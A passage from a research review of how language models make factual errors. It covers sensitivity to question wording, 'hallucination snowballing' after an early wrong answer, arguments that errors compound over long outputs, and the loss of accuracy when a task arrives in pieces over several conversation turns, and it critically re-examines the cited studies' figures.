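The rates don't apply to everyday use, since most users aren't trying to find a wording that fails. They may also be too high. DeepSeek-V3 judged whether a paraphrase kept the meaning both in training and in the final test, so Yu and colleagues' generator may have learned to write paraphrases that change the meaning but that DeepSeek-V3 accepts. And because users can't set GPT-5's temperature, it might have got some of these questions wrong if someone had repeated the original wording.

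### Why one study found no effect of phrasing

In their study of stored facts, Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference in models' grades between questions worded closely to the Wikipedia page and more conversational versions. They compared the distributions of grades in 104 tests, which covered 13 models, with and without thinking, on direct and reverse questions in both open and multiple-choice form. Chance alone would make about five of 104 tests look significant at the usual 5% threshold, and none were significant after a correction for this.

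This seems hard to reconcile with GPT-4.1 changing its verdict on one in seven SimpleQA questions. The choice of models can't explain the difference, because both studies tested GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini. Calderon and colleagues also tested Gemma 3 1B, and Faghih and colleagues found that smaller models were generally more sensitive to wording.

The choice of paraphrases probably explains some of the difference. The conversational questions in Calderon and colleagues' study stayed close to the originals. In the question about the band Love and Money, for example, "three former members of Friends Again" became "three guys from Friends Again", and every name stayed the same. Faghih and colleagues used several paraphrases per question, which gave a model more opportunities to fail, and rejected any that shared too many words with the original. Yu and colleagues selected wordings that made models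 fail. But even ordinary paraphrases of SimpleQA questions often changed GPT-4.1's answers, and annotators had accepted about 97% of those paraphrases.

The studies seem to conflict mostly because they compared different things. A test of whether two sets of grades have the same distribution can't detect changes that cancel out, so it would almost certainly miss GPT-4.1's 45 losses and 46 gains on SimpleQA. Calderon and colleagues' result therefore means that conversational wording is no worse overall than wording close to the source, though either may still fail on a particular fact.

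The studies also used different decoding methods. Calderon and colleagues sampled their answers, whereas Faghih and colleagues took one greedy answer per wording. Greedy decoding turns a slight shift between two nearly tied answers into a complete reversal, as in the Canberra example. The model may have been undecided on many of the questions whose answers flipped, whatever the wording, and its answers to those questions would then also have varied between sampled runs of a single wording. On commercial servers, rounding could have changed some of these close answers even without a new wording.

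To estimate how much wording adds to the variation from random sampling, one could collect two batches of answers to each wording of a question and check whether the share of correct answers differs more between wordings than between batches of the same wording. Calderon and colleagues already have eight answers to each wording for 2,150 facts, so splitting each set of eight in half would give a first estimate.

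## Why do models defend wrong answers with claims they can recognise as false?

As a model writes an answer, it continues from text that includes what it has already written. In 2023, researchers asked GPT-4 whether 9677 is a prime number, meaning one divisible only by 1 and itself. GPT-4 answered no and gave 13 × 745 = 9677 as the reason. The product is actually 9685, and 9677 is prime. In a separate conversation, GPT-4 correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677.

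In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2024) describe this case as hallucination snowballing, in which a model makes further false claims to stay consistent with an earlier error in the same answer. They argue that the false factor doesn't come from a gap in the model's knowledge, because the model rejects it when the earlier error is no longer in the text.

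### Answering before working it out

Zhang and colleagues expected snowballing when a model gives its answer before the explanation and needs more steps of computation to find that answer than it can complete before its first word.

People usually answer a yes-or-no question with "yes" or "no" and then give their reasons, and models have learned to do the same. In these experiments, the first token was "Yes" or "No" in 95.7% of GPT-4's answers and 98.4% of GPT-3.5's. That word stays in the text and influences everything after it. After "No, 9677 is not a prime number", the obvious continuation is a pair of factors. But 9677 is prime, so any factors the model gives must be false, and it can avoid this second error only by retracting its original answer.

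The condition about computation comes from how models are built. Every token passes through the same fixed number of layers, so a model can do only a limited number of calculations in sequence before it produces its first word. Checking whether a series of flights connects two cities can take more, because each flight's destination determines which flights to check next. Writing out the steps gets around the limit because each new token starts another pass through the layers, which can use the results already written.

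Zhang and colleagues support this with a 2023 theorem by Merrill and Sabharwal, which shows that a single pass can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are roughly the problems that many simple units working in parallel can solve in a fixed number of rounds, however large the input. Finding routes in a network and testing for primes are both outside this class if some standard but unproven conjectures hold.

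The theorem concerns problems that can grow without limit, though, and the questions in the experiments were small. There are only about 2,100 primes between 1,000 and 20,000, the range the researchers used, so a large model could have memorised them. No route in the flight questions was longer than two flights. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the limit applies only above a certain level of difficulty, but they don't show that their questions reach it. Their third set of questions, about senators, requires a search through stored facts, and the theorem doesn't cover that. The theorem gives good reason to expect hasty answers to fail on large problems, but it doesn't explain the errors in these experiments.

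### Three sets of 500 questions

The researchers wrote 500 yes-or-no questions of each kind:

- The questions about primes asked whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 was prime. It always was, so the correct answer was always yes.
- The questions about senators asked whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college. The correct answer was always no.
- The questions about flights listed 12 one-way flights among 14 cities and asked whether a series of flights led from one city to another. The cities formed two groups with no flights between them, and the two cities in the question were always in different groups, so the correct answer was always no.

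GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA2-70B-chat, an open model from Meta, answered with greedy decoding. Whenever an answer was wrong, the researchers extracted the claim the model had used to support it and asked the same model about that claim in a new session. For example, GPT-4 wrongly factored 9791 as 13 × 751, so they asked it whether 9791 was divisible by 13, and then whether it was divisible by 751. It answered no both times.

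Each cell in the table gives the share of questions the model got wrong, followed by the share of those wrong answers whose supporting claim the model later rejected.

| Questions | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | LLaMA2-70B-chat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Primes | 68% wrong, 37% rejected | 75% wrong, 93% rejected | 50% wrong, 87% rejected |
| Senators | 31% wrong, 64% rejected | 87% wrong, 74% rejected | 53% wrong, 97% rejected |
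| Flights | 82% wrong, 97% rejected | 88% wrong, 94% rejected | 97% wrong, 97% rejected |

Averaged over the three sets, GPT-3.5 rejected 67% of its false claims, GPT-4 87% and LLaMA 94%. (The paper gives 68.6% for GPT-3.5 on senators, but its count of 98 out of 153 is 64%.) However, GPT-3.5 accepted most of its false factors even when shown them on their own, so those errors are not snowballing by the paper's definition.

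A model can defend a wrong answer by adding a false detail that reconciles it with a correct fact. In one answer about senators, GPT-4 answered that John P. Hale of New Hampshire had attended the University of Pennsylvania. In its explanation, it correctly gave Bowdoin College as the place he graduated from, but added that he later went to law school at Pennsylvania. In a new session, GPT-4 named only Bowdoin. The correct fact was therefore available to the model while it was defending the wrong answer.

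### What temperature, beam search and step-by-step prompts changed

Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.9 makes models choose words more randomly, which might prevent errors that start with the first word. It hardly changed the average error rates, which went from 83% to 82% for GPT-4, from 60% to 59% for GPT-3.5 and from 66.7% to 67.3% for LLaMA. The models still rejected most of their false claims when asked about them separately. Answers to individual questions may still have changed between runs. A model that opens with "Yes" in some runs and "No" in others could give opposite answers to the same question and invent evidence for each.

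Beam search is more promising because it keeps several partial answers going at once, so it can find a probable complete answer that greedy decoding misses because its first word is unlikely. Zhang and colleagues couldn't test it for the 2023 version of their paper because OpenAI's service didn't offer it. For the 2024 version, they ran it on LLaMA with ten partial answers. The error rate fell from 50% to 35% on questions about primes but rose from 53% to 73% on questions about senators.

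They conclude that beam search made no difference overall, and the average error rate was 66.7% with or without it. However, the figures for the flight questions may be a copying error, because they are identical to those in the row for temperature 0.6, including an inconsistency between two tables. The results for primes and senators are still enough to show that beam search isn't a reliable remedy.

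Asking the models to think step by step had a much larger effect on the two OpenAI models. GPT-4's error rate fell to 7% on primes, 4% on flights and 0% on senators. GPT-3.5 got almost every prime and senator question right but still got 28% of the flight questions wrong. LLaMA improved on flights and senators, but its error rate on primes rose from 50% to 73%.

Writing out the steps doesn't fully prevent early commitment, because a model can still commit to a wrong claim partway through its reasoning. In one answer, GPT-3.5 wrote that there were three flights from city E when there were only two, then listed the two real flights and invented a third. In a separate session, it recognised that the third flight didn't exist.

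The researchers then combined three questions into one, such as whether any of three numbers was not prime. Even with the step-by-step prompt, GPT-4 got 70% of the prime questions wrong, 60% of the senator questions and 40% of the flight questions. Having three chances to make a mistake can't explain this, since an error rate of 7.4% per number would lead to wrong answers on only about 21% of the groups of three numbers (1 − 0.926³). Zhang and colleagues looked through the outputs and found that the models were again answering too early. The questions may also be faulty, since the paper's example includes 2171, which is not prime (13 × 167).

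### How much of the error was a default answer?

Random guessing would give the right answer half the time. GPT-4 was wrong on 75% of the primes and on nearly 90% of the other questions, so it must have been biased towards one answer. Every question in a set had the same correct answer, so such a bias makes accuracy either very low or very high, depending on whether the favoured answer is correct.

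Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) showed how much this matters in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* by adding 500 composite (non-prime) numbers to the same 500 primes. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 called nearly 99% of the numbers composite. Its accuracy was 51%, about chance, but it would have been about 2% on the primes alone and nearly 100% on the composites alone.

The same problem affects the step-by-step results. Chen and colleagues found that a step-by-step prompt raised the March version of GPT-4 from 60% to 84% on their mixed set. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critical essay, tested the models on 500 harder composites, with no factors below 30, and found that the March version almost always called them prime. It would list possible factors and state that none worked, without doing the divisions. About 95% of the composites in this range have a factor below 30,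 which probably explains why GPT-4 looked so much better on the mixed set. The step-by-step prompt may therefore have cut GPT-4's errors on primes from 75% to 7% partly by changing its usual guess from "composite" to "prime".

This doesn't rule out snowballing, which concerns what a model writes after its first error, whatever caused it. But it means the error rates poorly measure how often a model would fail on a realistic mix of questions.

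### Recognising a false claim or just saying no

The follow-up questions have a similar weakness. A prime number is never divisible by 13 or 751, and an invented flight is never on the list, so the correct reply was no. A model that said no to every question of this kind would appear to recognise all of its false claims. To rule this out, one would also have to ask about true claims, such as whether 9685 is divisible by 13, and calculate

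recognition = share of "no" for false claims − share of "no" for true claims

Zhang and colleagues don't report whether GPT-4 rejects false factors more often than true ones. If it rejected 93% of false factors but also 90% of true ones, it would hardly be recognising which are false.

Their later results make this a real concern for the primes. They repeated the experiment in March 2024, after OpenAI had updated both of its models. GPT-3.5 got 95% of the primes wrong, up from 68%, and rejected 99% of its false factors, up from 37%. Better arithmetic could explain why it rejected more false factors, but not why it got more primes wrong. A stronger tendency to say no would explain both, because "no" is the wrong answer to "Is this number prime?" and the right answer to "Is it divisible by 13?"

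That explanation works less well for the other two sets, where the models wrongly said yes to the original question and then correctly said no to the follow-up. They can't have been saying no to everything, but they could still have had a different habit for each kind of question. However, GPT-4 also named the college Hale really attended, which a habit of saying no can't explain.

In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) avoided this problem by checking models' answers with open questions. They asked models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to name someone who met certain conditions, such as a politician born in New York City. If a model answered "Hillary Clinton", they asked it separately where Clinton was born. They kept a wrong answer only if the model's replies to these questions contradicted it, and they also collected correct answers that the replies supported. A model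 can't name a birthplace just by habitually saying no, so these models had the information they needed to reject their wrong answers. But Yang and Jia selected only wrong answers that the models contradicted, so their results don't show how common such answers are.

The models seldom retracted these wrong answers when they continued writing. On the questions with two conditions, Llama 3.1 8B retracted 26% of its wrong answers, Olmo 2 7B 13% and Qwen2.5 7B 11%. On questions that asked for the child of a given parent, the figures were 15%, 1.5% and 3%. The answers they did retract were mostly wrong, including about nine in ten or more of those on the questions with two conditions.

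### Consistency or prediction?

Zhang and colleagues hypothesise that models make false claims to stay consistent with what they have already written. This suggests a conflict in which the model has the truth available but prioritises consistency. Another reading, which needs no such conflict, is that the model is simply predicting how the text will continue, and a text that says "No, 9677 is not a prime number" will usually continue with factors. Zhang and colleagues support this reading themselves when they argue that published text seldom shows a writer making a mistake and then correcting it, because writers remove their mistakes before publication. A model trained on such text has little basis for predicting a retraction.

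*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains why prediction goes wrong when a model continues its own text. In its example, one box contains a prize and another contains a frog. An expert who has been told where the prize is always opens the box with the prize. A model learns from records of the expert's choices, which don't include what the expert was told. After seeing the expert open box 1, the model correctly predicts a prize.

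Now the model has to choose a box itself. It doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks one at random. If it treats its own choice in the same way as the expert's, it becomes certain that it has found the prize, although the real chance is one half:

P(prize | expert opened box 1) = 1

P(prize | do(open box 1)) = 1/2

The "do" marks an action that the model chose without the expert's information. Ortega and colleagues call the mistaken certainty a self-delusion, because the model treats its own action as evidence about the world. In their theory, the model avoids this by learning from the results of its actions but not from the fact that it chose them. They also show that the delusion disappears if the model can see where the prize is.

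In a text about prime numbers, the expert is a writer who has checked the number before saying that it isn't prime. GPT-4 wrote "No" without checking, then continued as if such a writer had supplied the word. The comparison isn't exact, because the prize is hidden, while 9677 is given in the question and that is enough to determine whether it is prime. But a model that hasn't done the calculation is in much the same position as one that can't see into the box.

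A later project described by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, applies the theory to assistants based on language models. It adds that a model's earlier output also serves as evidence of how the writer tends to act. If so, a blunder at the start of an answer should point to a careless writer, making further blunders more likely. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) gives a related explanation of snowballing, arguing that false or repeated statements in the context strengthen learned associations with the wrong answer.

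If a model defended an error because it favoured consistency over truth, its hidden states should still mark the answer as false. Yang and Jia tested this with probes trained on correct and incorrect answers to other questions. The probes were poor at separating right from wrong among the models' own answers, even though the models could recognise these same errors when asked separately. The probes were much better at predicting which answers a model would retract. Yang and Jia conclude that a model usually keeps a wrong answer because it "believes" the answer at that moment, meaning that its hidden states resemble those for correct answers.

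They then changed the hidden states at the last token of the answer. Pushing these states towards "incorrect" made the models retract more than 70% of all answers, and pushing them towards "correct" reduced retractions to almost none. This shows that the direction the probes found affects what the models do next, but it may not represent truth, since the models also retracted most of their correct answers when pushed towards "incorrect".

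Llama often ended its answer right after the name, which partly explains why it didn't retract more of its wrong answers. When the researchers added "is" after the name, so that the model had to continue, it retracted 57% of its wrong answers to the questions with two conditions, up from 26%. The extra word made no difference on the questions about parents and children.

These results count against the idea that a model knowingly defends a falsehood, and fit the prediction reading better. They don't settle the matter, because Yang and Jia studied whether models keep a wrong answer, while Zhang and colleagues studied the new claims that models invent to support one. The favorable internal assessment may also have caused the wrong answer rather than resulted from it. A more direct test would be to tell a model that the opening "No" came from a coin toss. If the model had been treating the word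 as evidence, it should then invent far fewer factors, whereas a model that simply favors consistency should keep defending the answer.

Whichever reading is right, an opening error doesn't always lead to a false explanation. Chen and colleagues found that the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 tended to answer "No" first and then work through the steps. For 17077, those steps led it to conclude correctly that the number was prime, contradicting its initial "No". Zhang and colleagues also saw GPT-4 admit and correct an initial mistake in a few cases.

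### Newer models

No one appears to have published a rerun of the three sets of questions on models from 2025 or 2026. The latest figures are from March 2024, when GPT-4 got 76% of the questions wrong on average and rejected 93% of the false claims behind those answers. We can't assume that current models do equally badly, because reasoning models rarely have to commit to an answer with their first word. Yang and Jia left reasoning models out of their study because these models retract answers so often, although they also explore alternatives they don't need.

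According to *Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), later steps in a reasoning model's output tend to draw on earlier false ones, which makes the errors hard to correct, and a model that briefly reaches a correct step often fails to keep to it. The paper's example, a small model called R1-7B, sometimes identified that it had followed an irrelevant detail and tried to correct its course. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) found that when models reflect on their reasoning, they tend to favor agreement with the prompt over factual accuracy.

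Reasoning models also make errors that look like the opposite of snowballing. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) describes one model that tentatively settled on Freddie Keppard as the founder of a jazz group, then named Fred Hager in its final answer. A model that prioritised consistency would have kept Keppard. Another model in the paper repeated a false sentence until it ran out of room and never gave an answer, which fits the idea that a model builds on its own errors. A 2026 survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, reports that whether reasoning models hallucinate more than others overall is still in dispute.

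Two experiments from 2026 resemble the original one but don't replicate it. *MM-Snowball* (2026) tests models in conversations about images. An attacker slips a false premise into a question, for instance by mentioning something that isn't in the picture, and then asks questions that build on it. Models tended to go along with the conversation and stop relying on the image. But the first error came from the user, so this provides little evidence about how models treat their own mistakes. In the test by Hu and colleagues, models had the relevant facts in many of the cases where they named the wrong scientist, but these errors didn't depend on an earlier wrong answer.

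## Do errors multiply as an answer gets longer?

If one false claim can lead a model to write others that fit it, long answers are at a disadvantage, because they have more places for a first error. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who helped develop modern neural networks, argues that long answers are bound to fail. In his lecture slides, LeCun (2024) supposes that every token has the same probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

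P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1% per token, 37% of 100-token answers are correct, but at 1,000 tokens, only about 4 in 100,000 are. LeCun concludes that models that write one token at a time are "doomed" without a redesign.

By the same formula, a small gain in accuracy per step can make much longer tasks possible. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve it for the number of steps at which a model still succeeds half the time, which is ln 0.5 / ln(1 − e). An error rate of 1% per step gives 69 steps, and 0.1% gives 693.

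### What the formula assumes

One of LeCun's slides, which PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes, states the condition that errors are independent. According to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, LeCun called this a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. It matters less than it seems to. An answer has no errors only if each token is right after a series of right ones, so

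P(no error) = (1 − e₁) × (1 − e₂) × … × (1 − eₙ)

where eₜ is the chance that token t is wrong if all the tokens before it were right. This is true whether or not errors are independent. Whatever happens after the first error affects how many errors the answer contains, but not the chance that it contains none. Snowballing can therefore make bad answers much worse without making flawless ones any rarer. LeCun's formula only needs eₜ to stay about the same throughout the answer.

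It also assumes that every token matters, which is clearly too strict. When Qwen3-235B wrote about Richard Feynman, it could continue with "Queens, New York" or "New York City" and be right either way. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that only 5–10% of tokens are "key" tokens, whose correctness depends on distant context or on general knowledge. They give these tokens their own error rate:

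P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_other)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where k is the number of key tokens. Suppose a 100-token answer has nine key tokens, each wrong 1% of the time, and no errors elsewhere. It is then correct 91% of the time. But this example also has far fewer errors than LeCun's. If the average stays at one error per 100 tokens and all the errors fall on the nine key tokens, each of these is wrong 11% of the time, and the whole answer is correct only 35% of the time.

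Concentrating the errors therefore slows the decay only if k grows more slowly than the length of the answer. Arbuzov and colleagues suppose that it does, but their main evidence is a measurement in which about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depended on distant context. If that share is constant, k grows in proportion to the length. They concede that no one has measured k and the two error rates on the same benchmark.

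The assumption that a model never recovers from an error makes the biggest difference. Suppose a correct line of reasoning goes wrong with probability 1% at each step, and a wrong one gets back on track with probability 10%. If x is the share of runs that are currently in error, then

next x = 0.9x + 0.01(1 − x)

This settles at x = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.10), or about 9%. After 20 steps x is already 8%, and it hardly grows after that. At step 100, 91% of the runs are on track, compared with 37% under LeCun's assumptions. But 63% of the runs have made at least one error. These errors may not matter in a mathematics problem, where a model can correct itself before giving the result, but they do matter in a biography if the false sentences stay in the text. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, also accepts the algebra and treats whether errors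 are independent and whether models recover from them as questions for experiments.

### Exposure bias

A well-known reason to expect errors to become more frequent after the first one is exposure bias, a difference between how a model is trained and how it is used. In basic training, a model predicts each token of a human text from the real tokens before it, so even after a wrong prediction, its next one starts from the correct text. When the model writes an answer, it predicts each token from the ones it has already written, including any mistakes.

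Suppose a model starts a biography of a chemist by calling her a painter. Its training data contains many biographies of painters but few texts that make this mistake and then continue accurately, so its next sentences may well describe exhibitions.

Arbuzov and colleagues trace the idea to a 2015 paper by Bengio and colleagues, who proposed scheduled sampling, a method that sometimes replaces the real tokens in training with the model's own predictions. Sinha and colleagues cite another 2015 proposal, by Ranzato and colleagues, to use reinforcement learning. The model writes its own text during training and receives a reward for the result, so it can learn to correct its mistakes instead of adding to them. Reasoning models get a lot of this training, which should weaken their exposure bias.

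### Adding numbers for a hundred turns

Sinha and colleagues tested whether a model's errors lead to more errors, using a task that requires almost no knowledge or planning. The model receives a dictionary that maps five-letter words to numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, it gets one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. A turn counts as correct if the new total follows from the model's previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an earlier mistake doesn't automatically make later turns wrong.

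Most of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models were almost perfect on the first turn when they answered without intermediate steps. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would take 69 turns to reach that point. The models' accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on.

This could happen because the text gets longer or because it contains more errors. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were right, large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 still had nearly perfect accuracy. Their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose. Increasing model size reduced the loss of accuracy from longer text but not the loss from earlier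 errors.

Sinha and colleagues call this influence of earlier output "self-conditioning". They compare it to the way models learn a task from examples in the prompt, since a history full of wrong sums is also a set of examples. The comparison suggests a limit to the result, because the models may have been imitating a pattern of random mistakes that they would never have made themselves.

Thinking removed the effect in the Qwen3 models. With thinking turned on, their accuracy at turn 100 was about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their intermediate steps didn't refer back to those answers. Prompting other models to write out their steps didn't have this benefit, so the Qwen3 models' training probably matters. The effect may also disappear because these models no longer see their intermediate steps from earlier turns, which leaves them less to imitate.

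Hiding all but the latest turns also helped a non-thinking model, though this shortened the text as well as removing errors. Hiding turns works only for tasks like this one, where the latest total contains everything the model needs. Telling models to check their previous total helped less. Gemma 3 improved at first but ran out of space sooner, and the thinking Qwen3 models hardly improved, partly because they made new mistakes while checking.

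The researchers also gave models many words in a single turn and looked for the longest list each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Among the three models, all from 2025, GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. Under LeCun's assumptions, GPT-5's result implies about one error in 10,000 additions. The model may have made more errors and corrected them, which can't be seen from the final total.

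### A planted error in a biography

In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o wrote biographies of 183 people with greedy decoding. The share of correct facts fell from 94.5% to 90.5% as the requested length rose from 100 to 500 words.

To test whether early errors caused the decline, the researchers changed a fact in the first sentence and let GPT-4o continue. In one case, they changed Harrison Ford's date of birth from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943. On average, the second sentence was 91.5% correct after a changed opening and 92.0% correct after the original one. Everything after the first sentence was 91.2% correct with the changed opening and 90.8% correct with the original, so the planted errors did not lower accuracy across the rest of the answer.

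The length of the preceding text was not the cause either. A 200-word section on a person's career was about 92.5% correct whether it followed 100 or 400 words on another part of the person's life. Zhao and colleagues instead blame "facts exhaustion", meaning that the model uses its most reliable facts first and then fills the remaining space with less certain ones. They tested this by comparing 400 words on one topic with 200 words on each of two topics. Accuracy was 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points higher with two topics.

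The planted errors were mild, however, and the first sentence was still 83% correct after the change. A model needs few further false statements to stay consistent with a wrong date of birth, but after writing "9677 is not a prime number" it may go on to give false factors. Calling Ford a chemist would have been a harder test.

Even without snowballing, long biographies are rarely free of errors. If a biography contains 60 facts, each with an independent 9% chance of being wrong, fewer than 1 in 200 biographies will be entirely correct. LeCun is right about this, although most of the facts in those biographies are still true.

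### Do false claims spread faster in bigger models?

In the preprint *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) argues that false claims do lead to more false claims and that the effect is stronger in bigger models. The study covers 11 open models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, all with thinking turned off. A Claude model divided their answers into separate claims and checked them, mostly by searching the web. Claims without support counted as false.

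Chakrabarti then calculated how often a claim was false after a true claim and after a false one. The table leaves out answers whose claims were all true or all false.

| Model | False after a true claim | False after a false claim | Ratio | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 74% | 80% | 1.08 | 6 points |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 48% | 68% | 1.40 | 20 points |
| Qwen3 4B | 39% | 60% | 1.54 | 21 points |
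| Qwen3 8B | 29% | 50% | 1.71 | 21 points |

The ratio rises with model size, but the difference is almost constant from 1.7B parameters upwards. The ratio keeps rising because bigger models make fewer false claims after true ones, which is an improvement.

These figures also don't show that one false claim caused the next. If a model invents a book, the title, year and publisher may count as three false claims. A model may also move from a well-known part of a topic to an obscure one, where it gets several things wrong in a row. The difference between the two percentages roughly equals the correlation between neighboring claims, which is about 0.2 for the three larger models. Zhao and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.1 between neighboring facts in GPT-4o's biographies, and almost none between facts further apart.

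Random sampling doesn't explain the clustering, since Chakrabarti also found it with greedy decoding on a smaller set of prompts.

On LongFact++, a set of open-ended factual prompts, about 38% of Qwen3 1.7B's claims were false at the start of its answers and 57% at the end. For Qwen3 32B, the share rose from 11% to 28%. The 32B model was more reliable by ordinary standards, since a smaller share of its claims was false at the end of its answers than the 1.7B model's at the start. The claim that bigger models are less reliable rests mainly on comparing the starts of answers with the ends. The relative increase in false claims was about three times as large for the 32B model, but the increases in percentage points were similar, at 17 for the 32B model and 19 for the 1.7B model.

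The paper's most dramatic figure, a 39-fold growth in this relative increase, comes from biographies in which about 90% of the 1.7B model's first claims were false. That share could rise by only about 11% of its value, so the small model's relative increase had to be small. The general pattern could also arise because a model with many reliable facts starts well, then has to guess more once it has used them.

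### Correcting a model with a stronger one

To explain why false claims cluster, Chakrabarti compares each model's probabilities with those of a stronger model. For a possible next token x, the disagreement is

δ(x) = log(model's probability of x / stronger model's probability of x)

Chakrabarti uses "bias" for the average of δ over the tokens the model might draw, and "risk" for the variance of δ. The average of δ², the squared disagreement, is exactly bias² + risk.

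Suppose a model gives Canberra and Sydney 50% each, while the stronger model gives Canberra 80% and Sydney 20%. The disagreement is −0.47 for Canberra and 0.92 for Sydney. Bias² is 0.05 and risk is 0.48, so risk is about nine tenths of the total. In the Qwen3 models, risk's share rose from 31% at 1.7B to 49% at 14B, although both bias² and risk shrank.

Chakrabarti thinks bias reflects gaps in a model's knowledge and risk reflects how it selects among candidate answers. The Canberra example makes this doubtful. The weaker model gives Sydney too high a probability, which is a factual error, yet nearly all of the disagreement counts as risk. And if both models gave each city a 50% probability, the risk would be zero, even though a random draw would be wrong half the time.

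In the main experiment, the stronger model followed along while a weaker one wrote. Where the stronger model favored a token that the weaker one greatly underrated, the software adjusted the weaker model's probabilities for a couple of tokens:

new probability of x ∝ old probability of x × exp(−λ(δ(x) − bias)² + νδ(x))

The λ term makes a token less likely the further its disagreement is from the average, and ν is set to keep that average the same. The procedure therefore reduces risk without changing bias. It removed 35–74% of the false claims in the rest of the answer across six models from three families. In Qwen3 8B, the share of false claims fell from 35% to 13%.

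This is a large reduction, but it relies on information from the stronger model. A token to which the weaker model gives a high probability and the stronger one a low probability will usually be far from the average, so the procedure suppresses it. Chakrabarti notes that the procedure also suppresses tokens the stronger model rates much more highly, so it doesn't simply supply the right answer. Still, the stronger model determines which tokens to suppress, so the result can't show that the weaker model already contained the facts. Each Qwen3 and OLMo model contributed only about 20 answers, and each model's published reduction is the best from several settings, chosen after the results were known. Chakrabarti describes the procedure as a ceiling, not a method ready for use.

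A second experiment tested more directly whether errors spread. It took answers with two false claims in a row and adjusted the probabilities only between the two. The second claim changed from false to true in 21–60% of cases. But the experiment used only answers whose second claim was false, so redrawing those claims without any adjustment would also have made some of them true. According to the table, Qwen3 8B's next claim after a false one is true about half the time. The adjustment made Qwen3 8B's second claim true in 33–39% of cases, which is no better than one might expect from redrawing alone.

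Chakrabarti also reports that semantic entropy, which measures disagreement between sampled answers, was 28–34% lower for false claims that followed another false claim than for the first false claim in an answer. Checks that compare repeated answers may therefore miss errors in the middle of a false passage. Part of the drop may come from how the study applied the measure. If a model invents a detail in one answer and none of the other answers mention it, those answers all fall into the same group, and the entropy is zero.

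### Errors across the turns of a conversation

In a conversation, a model's earlier replies stay in the text it continues, even if the user never disputes them. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, studied this by dividing programming, arithmetic and writing tasks into pieces. In one problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. Another model plays the user, first asking only when the boy will be ready, then revealing at most one further piece in each turn.

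Fifteen models attempted each task ten times at temperature 1. Their scores were on average 39% lower when they received a task in pieces over several messages than when they received it all at once. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy in arithmetic fell from 90% to 64%. Splitting the tasks also changed their wording, but this explains little of the drop, because models that received all the pieces in a single message kept 95% of their original score.

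Laban and Hayashi split this loss into a fall in aptitude and a rise in unreliability. Aptitude, a task's 90th-percentile score across its ten runs, fell by only 16%. Unreliability, the gap between the 90th- and 10th-percentile scores, more than doubled. Models could often still do the task, but they succeeded in only some conversations.

These measures exaggerate the contrast. On a task scored as right or wrong, two correct runs out of ten are enough for full aptitude. If the chance of a correct run falls from 0.95 to 0.65, aptitude stays near 100, while unreliability, with percentiles calculated in the usual way, rises from about 12 points to about 92.

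Switching to greedy decoding, by lowering the temperature from 1 to 0, cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 18 points to 3 when it received the whole task at once. But about 30 points remained when it received the task in pieces, even with the simulated user also at temperature 0. Rounding can still change a token in an early reply at that setting, and a different reply may prompt a different message from the user, so small differences can grow over the conversation.

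The models often proposed a complete solution before they had all the information. They filled the gaps with assumptions and then relied too heavily on their earlier attempts. An experiment supports this explanation. GPT-4o solved 59% of the tasks in ordinary conversations, 77% when a final message repeated all the pieces, and 91% when it got all the pieces at once.

GPT-4o had not yet solved 41% of the tasks when it got the final message, and it then solved fewer than half of those. Without the earlier conversation, it should have solved at least three quarters of them, even if they included every task it failed when it got all the pieces at once. The earlier turns therefore hurt its performance even when the last message contained everything it needed.

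The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost about as much performance in these conversations as the other models did, whereas thinking protected the Qwen3 models in the adding task. A model that adds numbers can recompute each total from the words it has received. But in these conversations, a model has to combine the pieces of information the user gives while its own assumptions remain in the text. The reasoning models' replies were also 33% longer, which left more room for assumptions.

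*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the drop to a gap between what the user means and what the model takes the user to mean, rather than to unreliability in the models themselves. It reports that a method for closing this gap considerably reduces the drop. Both explanations may be right, because a model that misunderstands an incomplete request and answers anyway leaves a wrong answer in the conversation for its later replies to build on.

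## How does preference training change the odds of a correct answer?

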